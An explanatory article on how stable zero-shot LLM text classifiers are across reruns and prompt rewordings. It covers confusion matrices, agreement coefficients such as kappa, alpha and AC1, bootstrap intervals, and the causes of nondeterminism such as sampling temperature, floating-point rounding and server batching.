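# Stability of Zero-Shot LLM Text Classifiers Across Reruns and Prompt Wordings

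## Zero-shot classification, confusion matrices and two kinds of noise

Text classification is the task of giving each text one label from a fixed list. A political scientist might sort speeches by topic, and a software team might sort user reports into bugs and non-bugs. This used to need either human coders, who followed a written codebook of definitions and rules, or a classifier trained on a large hand-labelled sample. Large language models (LLMs) offer a cheaper method. The researcher writes an instruction in ordinary language (the prompt), sends it to the model with each text, and records the label the model returns. This is called zero-shot classification when the prompt contains no labelled examples.

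Rerunning an LLM classifier on the same texts can change its labels, and so can rewording the prompt. The classifier's overall score against human labels may barely move when this happens, so an unchanged score is weak evidence that the labels are stable.

### From an instruction to a label

An LLM predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from the text before it. Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren (2026), in *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation*, compare it to an enormous logistic regression that computes thousands of numerical features from the input, weights them, and produces a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A prompt that ends by asking for "Support", "Oppose" or "Neutral" turns labelling into text completion. *TextReasoningBench* (2026) defines the predicted label as the category y with the highest probability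 p(y | prompt(x)), where x is the text and prompt(x) is that text wrapped in the instruction. The model's parameters, the numbers it learned in training, do not change during classification.

*Beyond the Next Token* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes two common ways of getting from those probabilities to a label. The first picks the label word with the highest probability of being the next token. *BTZSC* (2026), a benchmark of zero-shot classifiers, does this by assigning each category a single character and comparing only the probabilities of those characters. The second lets the model write an answer and then searches it for a label, which can fail. *Text Classification in the LLM Era* (2025) reports that some open models added explanations in up to 10% of answers, although the prompt forbade it, and the study counted those answers as errors. Many researchers now force the model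 to answer in a set format, which removes most of this problem.

The probabilities also explain why some texts change label between runs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a post about a new tax gets Neutral 0.46, Oppose 0.44 and Support 0.10. If the software draws the label at random from these probabilities, Neutral comes up in 46% of passes. A setting called temperature sharpens or flattens the distribution. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula in which temperature divides the model's raw scores before they become probabilities. Lowering it from 1 to 0.2 all but eliminates Support for this post, but still leaves Neutral at 56% and Oppose at 44%. At the same setting, a post that starts at 0.80 for its top label gets that label more than 99.9% of the time. At temperature 0 the software always takes the top token,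 which should end the variation, but in practice a little remains because of the hardware and the way the model is served.

### Reruns, rewordings and changes of model

A run is one complete pass in which a model labels every text in a dataset with one prompt. Two runs can differ in several ways, so the value of comparing them depends on what the researcher kept constant.

| Comparison | What stays the same | What varies |
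|---|---|---|
| Rerun | Texts, prompt, model, settings | Chance in generation; computing conditions |
| Rewording | Texts, model, settings, categories, coding rules | The wording of the prompt, plus everything that varies in a rerun |
| Change of model | Texts, prompt, categories, coding rules | The model, plus everything that varies in a rerun |

The overlap in the last column matters because a reworded prompt is also a new run, so some of its label changes would have appeared without the rewording. A researcher who has run each prompt only once cannot tell how many.

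Rewording a prompt without changing the categories or coding rules takes some care. Liu (2026), in *What Is Actually Being Annotated?*, wrote 20 prompts for each of two datasets, half formal and half conversational, and changed only the wording, keeping the label set, criteria, formatting and temperature of 0 the same. One prompt told the model to examine a question's meaning and identify the type of answer it calls for; another asked what kind of answer a person asking that question would want. Camuffo and colleagues asked a model which of two business plans was likelier to succeed, from the viewpoint of an investor, a founder or an environmental activist, and its answers moved by as much as 85 percentage points. But a change of viewpoint arguably changes the question, so this result is weak evidence about sensitivity to wording alone.

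### The confusion matrix

Researchers check a model's labels against reference labels, which usually come from human coders and can themselves be wrong or contestable. A confusion matrix counts, for each reference label (row), how many texts received each model label (column). Correct labels lie on the diagonal, and every other cell counts one kind of error. Some papers, such as *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (Opitz, 2024), put predictions in the rows instead, so it helps to check the layout before copying a formula.

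The following example uses invented data. It has 1,000 posts about a policy, with reference labels Support for 300, Oppose for 300 and Neutral for 400. Runs A and B both use prompt 1, and run C uses a reworded prompt.

| Run | Reference label | Predicted Support | Predicted Oppose | Predicted Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Support | 240 | 10 | 50 |
| A | Oppose | 10 | 210 | 80 |
| A | Neutral | 30 | 20 | 350 |
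| B | Support | 241 | 9 | 50 |
| B | Oppose | 11 | 208 | 81 |
| B | Neutral | 28 | 21 | 351 |
| C | Support | 225 | 8 | 67 |
| C | Oppose | 8 | 185 | 107 |
| C | Neutral | 12 | 10 | 378 |

Several measures are computed from these counts. Accuracy is the diagonal total divided by the number of texts. Recall for a category is the share of its reference texts that the model labelled correctly, so Oppose recall in run A is 210/300. Precision is the share of the texts in a category's column, those the model gave that label, that were labelled correctly, so Oppose precision in run A is 210/240. Prevalence is a category's share of the reference labels, and predicted share is the fraction of texts to which the model gave that label (Opitz uses the count instead of the share and calls it "bias").

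| Measure | Run A | Run B | Run C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80.0% | 80.0% | 78.8% |
| Recall: Support | 80.0% | 80.3% | 75.0% |
| Recall: Oppose | 70.0% | 69.3% | 61.7% |
| Recall: Neutral | 87.5% | 87.8% | 94.5% |
| Precision: Support | 85.7% | 86.1% | 91.8% |
| Precision: Oppose | 87.5% | 87.4% | 91.1% |
| Precision: Neutral | 72.9% | 72.8% | 68.5% |
| Predicted Neutral share (prevalence 40.0%) | 48.0% | 48.2% | 55.2% |

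With the reworded prompt, run C classifies 28 more Neutral texts correctly than run A but 40 fewer Support and Oppose texts, so its accuracy is only 1.2 points lower. The estimated share of the public that is neutral, which was already too high in run A, rises by more than seven points.

The error profile gives, for each reference label, the share of texts that the model assigned to each wrong label. In run A, the model labeled 26.7% of Oppose texts Neutral and 3.3% Support. In run C, the figures are 35.7% and 2.7%. Under both prompts, the model rarely confuses Support with Oppose. It more often mislabels these texts as Neutral, and does so more under the reworded prompt.

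Something similar happens in real data. Gupta, Wright and Rodríguez-Pérez (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Improving LLM-Based Issue Classification through Domain-Informed Analysis*, had six LLMs sort 428 software issue reports into bugs from the project's own code, bugs from outside it, and non-bugs. Three runs per prompt agreed closely. But when they changed the prompt for one model, GPT-OSS-120B, accuracy rose only from 78.3% to 79.2%, while recall for outside bugs rose by 9.3 points. There were 107 outside bugs, so the model classified about ten more of them correctly. Its total number of correct answers rose by only about four, so it must have classified about six fewer reports correctly in the other two classes. The parallel is imperfect because their prompts contained worked examples, and the changed version dropped a decision rule, which goes further than rewording.

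Another weakness of accuracy is that it depends on the mix of texts, so which prompt looks better can change with the corpus. Törnberg (2024), in *Best Practices for Text Annotation with Large Language Models*, gives the standard warning that if one category makes up 90% of the data, a model that assigns it to everything scores 90%. Opitz makes the same point formally, since accuracy equals the average of the recalls weighted by prevalence. In the invented runs, if 80% of posts were Neutral and the rest split evenly, the same recalls would give run A 85.0% and run C 89.3%. If only 10% were Neutral, run A would score 76.3% and run C 71.0%.

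### Reliability and validity

Reliability is the degree to which a procedure gives the same label when someone repeats it. Validity is the degree to which the label captures the concept the researcher means to measure. A procedure can be reliable without being valid. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, point out that a rule such as counting a keyword is trivially repeatable but usually a poor measure of the concept behind it.

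Confusion matrices are useful for assessing validity but not very informative about reliability. Runs A and B have almost the same matrix, but because the matrices record only totals, as few as 5 or as many as 400 posts could have changed label between the runs. The higher number is possible if gains and losses within each row balance. Determining how many labels changed requires comparing the two runs text by text. The results are usually summarized with an agreement coefficient such as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance.

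Fang and colleagues tie this to two kinds of error. Random error scatters labels unpredictably, which lowers reliability. Systematic error pushes labels the same way each time, which threatens validity. In their example, an LLM scores how specific students' study goals are, from 0 to 2. Across ten conversations, it matched the expert three times and scored one point too high seven times. Averaging more runs would do little to correct errors that are all in the same direction. The model's stated reasons suggested that it was also giving credit for whether goals were measurable, a separate concept, and revising the prompt fixed most of the problem.

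When a model's label differs from the reference label, Nakamura and colleagues note, the model may be wrong, the human may be wrong, or the text and the coding rule may allow more than one reading. The last possibility is common enough to matter. They had three doctoral students recode texts from 14 political science studies. On one task, spotting emotive rhetoric, pairs of coders agreed on only 53% of texts, no better than chance. On another, a clearer codebook raised agreement among the same coders from about 0.27 to 0.64, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

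Repeated runs can help find bad reference labels. Zhang, Cai and Chen (2025), in *Beyond the Singular*, drew 50 answers per question from an LLM on a set of school mathematics problems and picked out 18 questions where the model answered consistently but almost always disagreed with the reference label. Eight of the 18 (44.4%) were mislabelled or ambiguous, and the model was wrong on the other 10.

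### Rerun noise and text-sampling noise

Two kinds of noise affect every number in the tables above. Rerun noise is the variation between runs when the same model labels the same texts with the same prompt. Text-sampling noise arises because a different 1,000 posts would have given different counts, even if the model always gave the same text the same label.

Zhang and colleagues separate them with a simple model. Each text has its own probability of coming out right on any given run. Let B be the variance of those probabilities between texts, and W the average variance within a text from run to run. For N texts and R runs, the variance of the accuracy score is

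(B + W/R) / N.

More runs shrink the W part only. More texts shrink both.

Two extreme cases could produce run A's accuracy. In the first, 800 posts come out right in every run and 200 come out wrong in every run, so B is 0.16 and W is 0. In the second, each post has an 80% chance of being right each time, so B is 0 and W is 0.16. The standard error of accuracy from a single run is 1.3 points in both cases. Rerunning the same posts would change nothing in the first case, but about 320 posts would switch between right and wrong in the second. A researcher cannot distinguish the two cases from one run. Two runs with equal accuracy are not enough either, unless the researcher has kept the individual labels.

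Confusing the two sources of noise leads to bad error bars. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) ran 16 models five times on each of 99 programming problems. Treating a model's 495 results as independent observations gave an interval that was typically about half as wide as it should be for predicting performance on new problems, because repeated attempts at the same problem don't show how performance varies across problems. The same interval was about twice as wide as it should be for the score on those 99 problems, because it included lasting differences in difficulty as if they were run-to-run chance. Pass-or-fail programming tasks differ greatly from opinion labels, so the size of these errors may not carry over, but the reasoning does.

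Each source of noise therefore needs its own test. Judging whether Oppose recall would be near 70% on the rest of the corpus requires an interval over texts. With 300 Oppose posts, the usual 95% interval runs from about 65% to 75%. That interval is not suitable for judging whether rewording the prompt changed the labels, because runs A and C labelled the same posts and any luck in the choice of posts affects both. The change in labels between A and C should instead be compared with the change between A and B, where only the run differs. A significance test also has to account for the fact that both runs labelled the same posts.

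Text-sampling noise also distorts the choice of prompt. Fang and colleagues warn that if a researcher tries several equally good prompts on one labelled sample, the winner will tend to be the one that happened to suit that sample, and its score will be too high. They advise splitting the labelled texts: 10–20% for drafting prompts, 40–60% for choosing among them, and 20–30%, untouched until the end, for the reported accuracy figure.

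## Statistics for agreement between sets of labels

Suppose that two of the invented runs, A and B, gave the same label to 946 of the 1,000 posts, and that runs A and C, which used different wordings, gave the same label to 886. Several statistics turn such counts into a measure of stability. They can give very different values for the same labels, mostly because they are based on different assumptions about how much agreement would occur by chance.

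### Percent agreement, total agreement and Gini impurity

Pairwise percent agreement is the share of texts that get the same label in two runs. It is 94.6% for A and B and 88.6% for A and C. With more than two runs, researchers usually average it over all pairs. It estimates how likely a text is to keep its label in another run, and it requires no reference labels.

Percent agreement does not show the direction of changes. If no post switched between Support and Oppose, the column totals of the confusion matrices determine how the others moved. In that case, 28 posts moved into Neutral and 26 moved out between A and B, which nearly cancels. Between A and C, 93 moved in and only 21 moved out, so the Neutral share rose by seven points. Percent agreement reflects only the total number of changes, 54 and 114. Kappa and related statistics have the same limitation.

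The total agreement rate at N runs is the share of texts that get the same label in all N. Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, defined two versions. One requires the model's raw text to match character for character. The other compares only the answer extracted (parsed) from that text, so different phrasing around the same answer doesn't count as disagreement. In ten runs of GPT-4o on 250 questions about humorous edits of band and film names, the parsed answer was the same every time for 95.2% of questions, but the raw text was the same every time for none. A study that uses only the labels needs the parsed version. Neither version measures correctness, since ten identical wrong answers count as full agreement.

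The total agreement rate cannot rise as runs are added, and how fast it falls depends on how the flips are spread across texts. For example, in a task with two labels, pairs of runs could agree on 97.5% of texts because 5% of texts get either label with equal probability and the rest never change, or because every text has a 98.7% chance of getting its usual label on any run.

| Number of runs (N) | Total agreement rate if 5% of texts are coin flips | Total agreement rate if every text flips slightly |
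|---|---|---|
| 2 | 97.5% | 97.5% |
| 3 | 96.3% | 96.3% |
| 5 | 95.3% | 93.8% |
| 10 | 95.0% | 88.0% |
| 30 | 95.0% | 68.2% |

The cases look identical with two or three runs but are seven points apart by ten. A total agreement rate therefore means little without the number of runs, N, and rates from studies with different N are not comparable. A rate that levels off as N increases suggests a fixed set of unstable texts, which a person could review.

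Per-text Gini impurity helps to find those texts. For text i it is

1 − Σₖ pᵢₖ²,

where pᵢₖ is the share of runs that gave text i the label k. This is the probability that two labels drawn at random, with replacement, from the text's runs will differ. *LLMs are One-Shot URL Classifiers and Explainers* (2024) used it on five runs per model over web addresses that were either benign or phishing. Five identical labels give 0, and a four-to-one split gives 0.32. Averaged over texts and multiplied by N/(N − 1), Gini impurity equals one minus the pairwise percent agreement, so it is the same information broken down by text.

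Nakamura and colleagues computed this statistic across 13 models instead of across runs. In the seven tasks where human coders agreed most, it averaged 0.250 on texts the coders disagreed on and 0.075 on the rest. They report that repeated runs of a single model can also flag ambiguous texts, though less reliably for some models than others. A high value is a good reason to reread the text and the coding rule. A value of 0 from a handful of runs is weaker evidence, because a text with a 90% chance of getting its usual label on each run will get that label five times in a row 59% of the time.

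### Kappa and alpha

Two runs that ignored the posts altogether would still agree on some of them. If each called 48% of posts Neutral at random, they would agree on Neutral for 23% of posts. Chance-corrected coefficients try to remove this. Most have the form

coefficient = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ),

where Pₒ is the observed share of agreement and Pₑ is the share expected by chance. A value of 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is agreement at the chance baseline, and negative values are possible. Menzner and Leidner (2026), in *Multi-Label Agreement*, point out that the data never show Pₑ directly. It follows from a model of how the labels would fall if the runs had nothing in common, and the coefficients differ mainly in that model.

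Cohen's kappa compares two sets of labels, using each set's own label shares to calculate the agreement expected by chance, Pₑ = Σₖ pₐₖ p_bₖ, where pₐₖ and p_bₖ are the shares of label k in the two sets. Runs A and B both put 28.0% of posts in Support, and they put 24.0% and 23.8% in Oppose and 48.0% and 48.2% in Neutral, so Pₑ is 0.367. Their observed agreement is 0.946, so kappa is (0.946 − 0.367) / (1 − 0.367) = 0.91. For runs A and C, Pₑ is 0.382 and kappa is 0.82.

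Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to any number of runs. If rᵢₖ is the number of runs that gave text i the label k, and there are T texts and N runs, then

Pₒ = (1/T) Σᵢ Σₖ rᵢₖ(rᵢₖ − 1) / (N(N − 1)) and Pₑ = Σₖ p̄ₖ²,

where p̄ₖ is the share of label k among all the labels from all the runs. Pooling the shares makes sense for reruns, which are interchangeable. Two prompts are not interchangeable, and Cohen's kappa suits them better. *Reliable but Design-Sensitive* (2026) follows this division: Fleiss' kappa across three reruns of each model and task design, then Cohen's kappa between designs, using each text's most common label from the three runs. Putting everything into one coefficient blurs the two. If runs B and C also agree on 886 posts, Fleiss' kappa over A, B and C is 0.85, a blend of the 0.91 for the rerun and the 0.82 for the rewording.

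Krippendorff's alpha is α = 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, defines Dₒ as the disagreement observed within texts and Dₑ as the disagreement expected if chance, rather than the texts, had determined the labels. For unordered categories with no missing labels, Dₑ is Fleiss' expected disagreement, 1 − Σₖ p̄ₖ², multiplied by M/(M − 1), where M is the total number of labels. This correction has almost no effect on the 2,000 labels of runs A and C, but it matters in small samples. In Krippendorff's example with 20 labels, two observers agree on 6 of 10 items, and alpha is 0.095, while Fleiss' formula gives 0.048.

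Alpha has two advantages. It can include texts with missing labels, as long as each text has at least two. It can also treat some disagreements as worse than others, so that a flip from Support to Oppose counts more than a flip from Support to Neutral. The choice of weights can change alpha considerably. On one small set of ratings from four observers, Krippendorff gets 0.743 when treating the labels as plain categories and 0.849 when treating them as points on a numerical scale. Artstein and Poesio, in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, argue that weighted coefficients suit many annotation tasks better, but concede that they make the value even harder to interpret.

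### When one label is rare

If two runs each mark 20 of 1,000 texts as positive, with 10 of them in common, the runs agree on 980 texts. Chance alone would produce agreement on about 961, so kappa is only 0.49. Gwet's AC1, a coefficient designed for this situation, is 0.98.

| Comparison | Percent agreement | Cohen's kappa, Fleiss' kappa and alpha | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs A and B | 94.6% | 0.915 | 0.921 |
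| Runs A and C | 88.6% | 0.815 | 0.835 |
| Rare label | 98.0% | 0.490 | 0.979 |

AC1 has the same form as kappa with a different baseline:

Pₑ = (1/(q − 1)) Σₖ p̄ₖ(1 − p̄ₖ),

where q is the number of categories. Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, objected that kappa treats every label as if it might be a guess. Gwet assumed that a rater guesses on some texts and is certain about the rest, and estimated the share of guesses from how evenly the labels are spread. When one label dominates, this share is small. In the rare-label example Pₑ is 0.039 for AC1 and 0.961 for kappa.

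In an example from Gwet, two raters classify 125 people. Both call the same 118 positive, so they agree on 94.4%, yet Fleiss' kappa is −0.03 and AC1 is 0.94. The raters disagree on the other seven people and never both call the same person negative. The data therefore give no evidence that they could tell the two groups apart, which is roughly what a kappa near zero should indicate. Gwet, however, took the negative value as a defect of kappa.

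AC1 has the opposite weakness. If two runs each marked 20 of 1,000 texts at random, they would have only 0.4 marked texts in common on average, but AC1 would still be about 0.96. Menzner and Leidner note that AC1 can be positive even when annotators label independently. They also cite the statisticians Vach and Gerke, who object that replacing kappa with AC1 changes the quantity being estimated and doesn't correct the estimate.

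The high AC1 and middling kappa in the rare-label example are compatible. Suppose the model always labels 960 texts negative and labels each of the other 40 at random, with an even chance of a positive. Two runs would typically mark 20 texts each as positive and share 10. AC1 is high because the model labels nearly the whole corpus the same way every time. Kappa is middling because a positive label from one run has only an even chance of recurring in the next, and here the model hasn't reliably identified any positive text. This may not matter to a researcher who only wants the share of positives, but it is a problem for one who plans to analyse the positive texts. That researcher can measure it more directly by reporting how many of one run's positives the other run also marked.

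In real data, too, kappa and alpha can be low despite high raw agreement when one label is rare. Nakamura and colleagues found that human coders agreed on 90% of texts when looking for commercial issues and on 72% when looking for gun control, but alpha was lower for commercial issues (0.37 against 0.41) because few texts were positive. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026), annotators answered yes to one question in only 11.8% of cases, giving a kappa of 0.41 and an AC1 of 0.85. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) reports kappas of exactly 0.000 where one annotator used a single label throughout, because observed and expected agreement are then equal, however high they are.

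Kappa is also unstable when few texts are labeled positive. If two runs on 100 texts each mark 2 as positive and agree on 1 of them, kappa is 0.49. Changing one label in one run can raise it to 0.80 or lower it to −0.01.

For these reasons, *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports raw agreement alongside alpha and kappa. Menzner and Leidner recommend choosing the main coefficient before seeing the results, then reporting raw agreement, the frequency of each label and at least one alternative coefficient. Otherwise, a researcher with a rare label can pick whichever coefficient looks best.

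### Intervals that resample texts

Text-sampling noise affects these coefficients too, so each needs an interval. The bootstrap is the simplest general method. The researcher draws 1,000 posts at random, with replacement, from the original 1,000, keeps all the labels of each drawn post together, and recomputes the coefficient. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the values form the interval. For runs A and C, kappa's interval is roughly 0.78 to 0.85. For the rare label the interval is wider, roughly 0.3 to 0.7, because only 30 of the 1,000 posts have a positive label from either run.

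The same resamples can be used to compare a rerun with a rewording. Suppose that B and C agree on 886 posts and that no post got three different labels. The agreement between A and C is then 6.0 points lower than the agreement between A and B, with an interval of about 3.9 to 8.1 points, so the rewording changed more labels than this rerun did. The interval doesn't account for variation between runs, so only further reruns can show whether A and B were a typical pair.

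Resampling single labels instead of whole texts gives the wrong interval, for much the same reason that Zhou and colleagues got wrong intervals by counting repeated attempts as independent results. It splits up the labels of one text, duplicating some and losing others. If the software counts the copies as extra raters, with two runs half of the comparisons within a text compare a label with itself, which halves the disagreement. If it discards the copies, many texts lose the second label needed for any comparison. *Prompt Stability Scoring for Text Annotation with Large Language Models* (Barrie, Palaiologou and Törnberg, 2026) measures alpha with runs or prompt variants as the raters. For prompt variants, the main text describes a bootstrap over items, but the appendix shows that the code resamples individual annotation records. Users of the paper's package who want an interval over texts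 need to compute their own.

Gwet's jackknife, which recomputes the coefficient with one whole subject left out at a time, avoids the problem. Gwet also warns that the variance formula Fleiss published in 1971 assumes no agreement beyond chance, which makes it unsuitable for confidence intervals. Every method is less reliable when a label is rare. When Gwet simulated a trait present in 95% of people, the estimated variance of kappa was about a fifth of the true variance with 20 people and nearly right with 100. In the 100-text example, about one bootstrap resample in twenty would contain no positive labels. Kappa is then zero divided by zero, and the software has to drop the resample or assign a value.

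### Answers that software cannot parse

The agreement figure can change substantially depending on how one counts answers outside the list of labels. In *Reliable Decision Support with LLMs*, Megahed, Chen and colleagues (2025) had 14 models judge 1,350 financial news articles as positive or negative, five times each, with two worked examples in the prompt. About 2.4% of the answers were invalid, such as "neutral". The researchers computed percent agreement both by dropping invalid answers and by counting them against the model. An article with two positive labels and three invalid answers scores 100% under the first method and 40% under the second.

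Dropping invalid answers can reverse the ranking of two models. Phi4-mini, a small Microsoft model, gave invalid answers 6.2% of the time and five valid, identical labels for 88.1% of articles. GPT-4o-mini gave invalid answers 0.2% of the time and five valid, identical labels for 93.9% of articles. Alpha, which ignores missing labels, was still higher for phi4-mini (0.97 against 0.95). Fleiss' kappa and AC1 were undefined for models that returned only invalid answers for at least one article.

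Software can also understate agreement if it treats each malformed answer as a new category, because it then counts that answer as a disagreement about the text. Barrie and colleagues found low agreement across prompt variants when a model sorted survey answers about the most important issue facing the country, and agreement rose sharply once they removed malformed answers. Removing them did little for a task that predicted votes from sparse voter profiles, where the labels themselves were unstable. It is safest to report the invalid rate for each run, and agreement both with and without the invalid answers.

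### The 0.8 mark

Researchers often treat a kappa or alpha of 0.8 as good enough. Runs A and C pass with 0.82, even though Oppose recall fell by eight points. The interval around 0.82 also extends below 0.8, so the runs might have failed on another sample of posts.

The mark comes from content analysis, the systematic coding of texts by people. Reidsma and Carletta (2008) questioned its value for computational linguistics, noting that content analysts in the 1970s mainly used coded data to correlate two variables. Random coding errors usually weaken a correlation, so requiring a minimum reliability limits that effect. The requirement is less useful to a researcher estimating what share of the public is neutral. Kappa could be 0.82 whether 114 changed labels cancel out, leaving that share unchanged, or mostly go the same way, moving it by several points.

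Verbal scales have a similar problem. A widely used one by Landis and Koch calls kappas from 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial". *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1 when calculating inter-rater reliability* describes a pair of clinicians whose diagnoses of one personality disorder had a kappa of 0.565 and an AC1 of 0.757. On this scale, the same diagnoses would show "moderate" agreement by kappa and "substantial" agreement by AC1. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* therefore rules out applying the scale to AC1.

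Barrie and colleagues use 0.8 as a reference point and say explicitly that it is not a pass mark. For a reworded prompt, the model's agreement with itself across reruns is a more informative comparison. The drop from 0.91 for runs A and B to 0.82 for runs A and C suggests that the new wording changed the labels, even though 0.82 is above 0.8.

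## Why rerunning the same prompt changes labels, and how often

Of the 1,000 invented posts, 54 changed label between runs A and B, which used the same prompt, model and posts. Such changes come mostly from software that picks labels partly at random and from tiny rounding differences in the model's arithmetic. Both mainly affect texts whose top two labels are almost equally probable. The provider may also have changed the model between the two runs.

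### Random sampling and the gap between labels

Suppose a text has only two possible labels, and their log-probabilities (natural logarithms) differ by g. At temperature T, the software draws the weaker label with probability

w = 1 / (1 + e^(g/T)).

When the logits of two labels differ by 2, the stronger label is about 7.4 times as probable as the weaker one at temperature 1, so the software draws the weaker label 12% of the time. That share falls to 5.4% at temperature 0.7 and about 0.005% at 0.2.

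| Gap in log-probability | Weaker label drawn at temperature 1 | At 0.7 | At 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 47.5% | 46.4% | 37.8% |
| 0.5 | 37.8% | 32.9% | 7.6% |
| 1 | 26.9% | 19.3% | 0.7% |
| 2 | 11.9% | 5.4% | 0.005% |
| 4 | 1.8% | 0.3% | under 0.001% |

If each run has probability w of drawing the weaker label, two runs disagree with probability 2w(1 − w). For a logit gap of 2, that is 21% at temperature 1 and 10% at 0.7. Over ten runs at temperature 1, there is a 72% chance that the labels are not all the same.

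LLMs acting as judges are also less consistent at higher temperatures. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) cites earlier studies in which judges repeated their verdict more than 95% of the time at temperature 0 and as little as 70% at temperature 1. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), LLMs scored the same essays repeatedly at temperatures 0.7 and 0. Sampling accounted for 38% to 100% of the variance between repeated scores, depending on the model. One model repeated its scores exactly at temperature 0, but the others still varied.

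### Rounding errors

Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order in which a processor adds them can change the total. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post by Horace He, gives an extreme example. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, but subtracting 10²⁰ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. LLMs compute long sums for every token, commonly in BF16, a 16-bit format that keeps far fewer digits than the 32-bit FP32.

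At temperature 0, a rounding error matters only if it reverses the order of the two most probable tokens. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death*, give an example in which the same model, with the same text so far, assigned 49.75% to "know" and 43.91% to "have" on one computing setup. On another, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%. The gap in log-probability had shrunk from about 0.12 to almost zero. A shift of that size could flip the label of the post from the first section, where Neutral at 0.46 and Oppose at 0.44 are only 0.04 apart in log-probability, but not that of a text with a gap of 2. Yuan and colleagues took the example from a point where two answers diverged, so most shifts are probably smaller.

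The study ran four open models at temperature 0 on mathematics and programming problems, using 12 setups that combined two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and batches of 8, 16 or 32 requests. For a small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, accuracy on one mathematics set had a standard deviation across the setups of 9.15 points in 16-bit precision (BF16) and zero in 32-bit precision (FP32). That set has only 30 problems, so one changed answer moves the score by 3.3 points. On a larger set, MATH500, the standard deviation in BF16 was about 1 point, although more than 90% of the answers diverged somewhere in their wording, compared with 2.2% in FP32.

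FP32 doubles memory use and running time. Yuan and colleagues therefore propose LayerCast, which stores the model in BF16 but calculates in FP32. It used 34% less memory than full FP32 and kept divergence below 3.4%.

### Other users' requests

Rounding alone doesn't explain why the same request to the same server gives different results. Yuan and colleagues attribute the differences to parallel threads that finish in an unpredictable order. Thinking Machines Lab argues that this explanation is incomplete. When Horace He repeated the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU, the results were identical to the last bit.

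According to the post, reruns can differ because servers process requests from many users together in batches. The low-level programs that do the arithmetic, called kernels, split long sums among processor cores, and the split can depend on batch size. A busier server forms larger batches, which can change the order in which the numbers are added and therefore how the results are rounded. So a researcher's labels can depend on how many other people are using the service.

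To test this, Thinking Machines Lab asked Qwen3-235B, a large open model, to write about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0. It got 80 different texts, and the most common one appeared 78 times. The lab then rewrote the kernels to add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, and all 1,000 new texts were identical. This strongly supports the batch explanation, though it comes from one prompt and one model. In a separate speed test on a smaller model, the rewritten kernels took 42 seconds for a job that normally took 26.

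LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a similar option for SGLang, a program for serving models. Neither approach gives identical results on all hardware. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) notes that batch-invariant kernels remove variation within one type of device, but their results still depend on the GPU's architecture.

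The batch explanation also fits an earlier result from Atil and colleagues, who sent five models the same questions ten times through hosted services, with temperature 0 and a fixed seed (the number that starts the random draws). With no examples in the prompt, Llama-3-8B gave the same parsed answer in all ten runs on 45.0% to 86.8% of questions, depending on the task. When they ran that model on their own GPUs without the usual speed optimisations, its output was deterministic. They could not inspect the hosted servers, so they presented shared batches only as a likely cause.

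### Longer outputs

A model that writes several hundred words before its label is more likely to reach a near-tie between tokens than one that writes only the label. As a rough illustration, if each token had an independent 0.1% chance of changing between runs, a one-token answer would change 0.1% of the time, a 100-token answer would differ somewhere about 10% of the time, and a 1,000-token answer about 63% of the time. Once one token differs, the model continues from a different text, so later probabilities can change much more than they would from rounding alone.

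In the Feynman test, all 1,000 texts matched for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". A researcher who had stopped each output at the length of a label would have seen no variation.

However, a different explanation doesn't always mean a different label. In *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), a study of LLMs taking a graduate economics exam, the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 attempted the same question twice. The derivations differed token by token, but the final answers were the same.

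Atil and colleagues found that agreement across reruns was lower when outputs were longer, both in the raw text and in the parsed answer. Question difficulty may explain some of this, because harder questions also tend to get longer answers. In the news study by Megahed and colleagues, the two least repeatable models at temperature 0 were small DeepSeek-R1 models, which write out reasoning before they answer. They gave five identical valid labels for 76.2% and 86.0% of articles, while the other 12 models ranged from 88.1% to 98.4%.

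Asking an ordinary model to explain its reasoning may reduce stability only slightly, at least on tasks where the answer is usually clear. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) tested 12 LLM judges five times each at temperature 0, using a basic prompt, one with detailed criteria and one asking for step-by-step reasoning. Agreement between runs never fell below 95.54% and varied by at most 0.37 points across prompt types.

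Restricting the model to a short label from a fixed list is still the safer default because it leaves fewer places for two runs to diverge. It doesn't work as well for reasoning models, which may produce a long hidden text before a one-word answer. *Distractor-Aware Truncation* (2026), for example, raised the output limit on one task from 256 to 2,048 tokens for GPT-5.5 because the model's reasoning counted towards the limit.

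### Silent model updates

A provider can replace the model behind an unchanged name, and a researcher who repeats a job months later may not be able to tell the effect from rerun noise. *Ask a Language Model for Lottery Numbers* (2026) recorded the model name that each service returned with its answers. Requests for "mistral-large-latest" returned the same name, which doesn't identify a version. A dated name such as "gpt-5.5-2026-04-23" is more informative.

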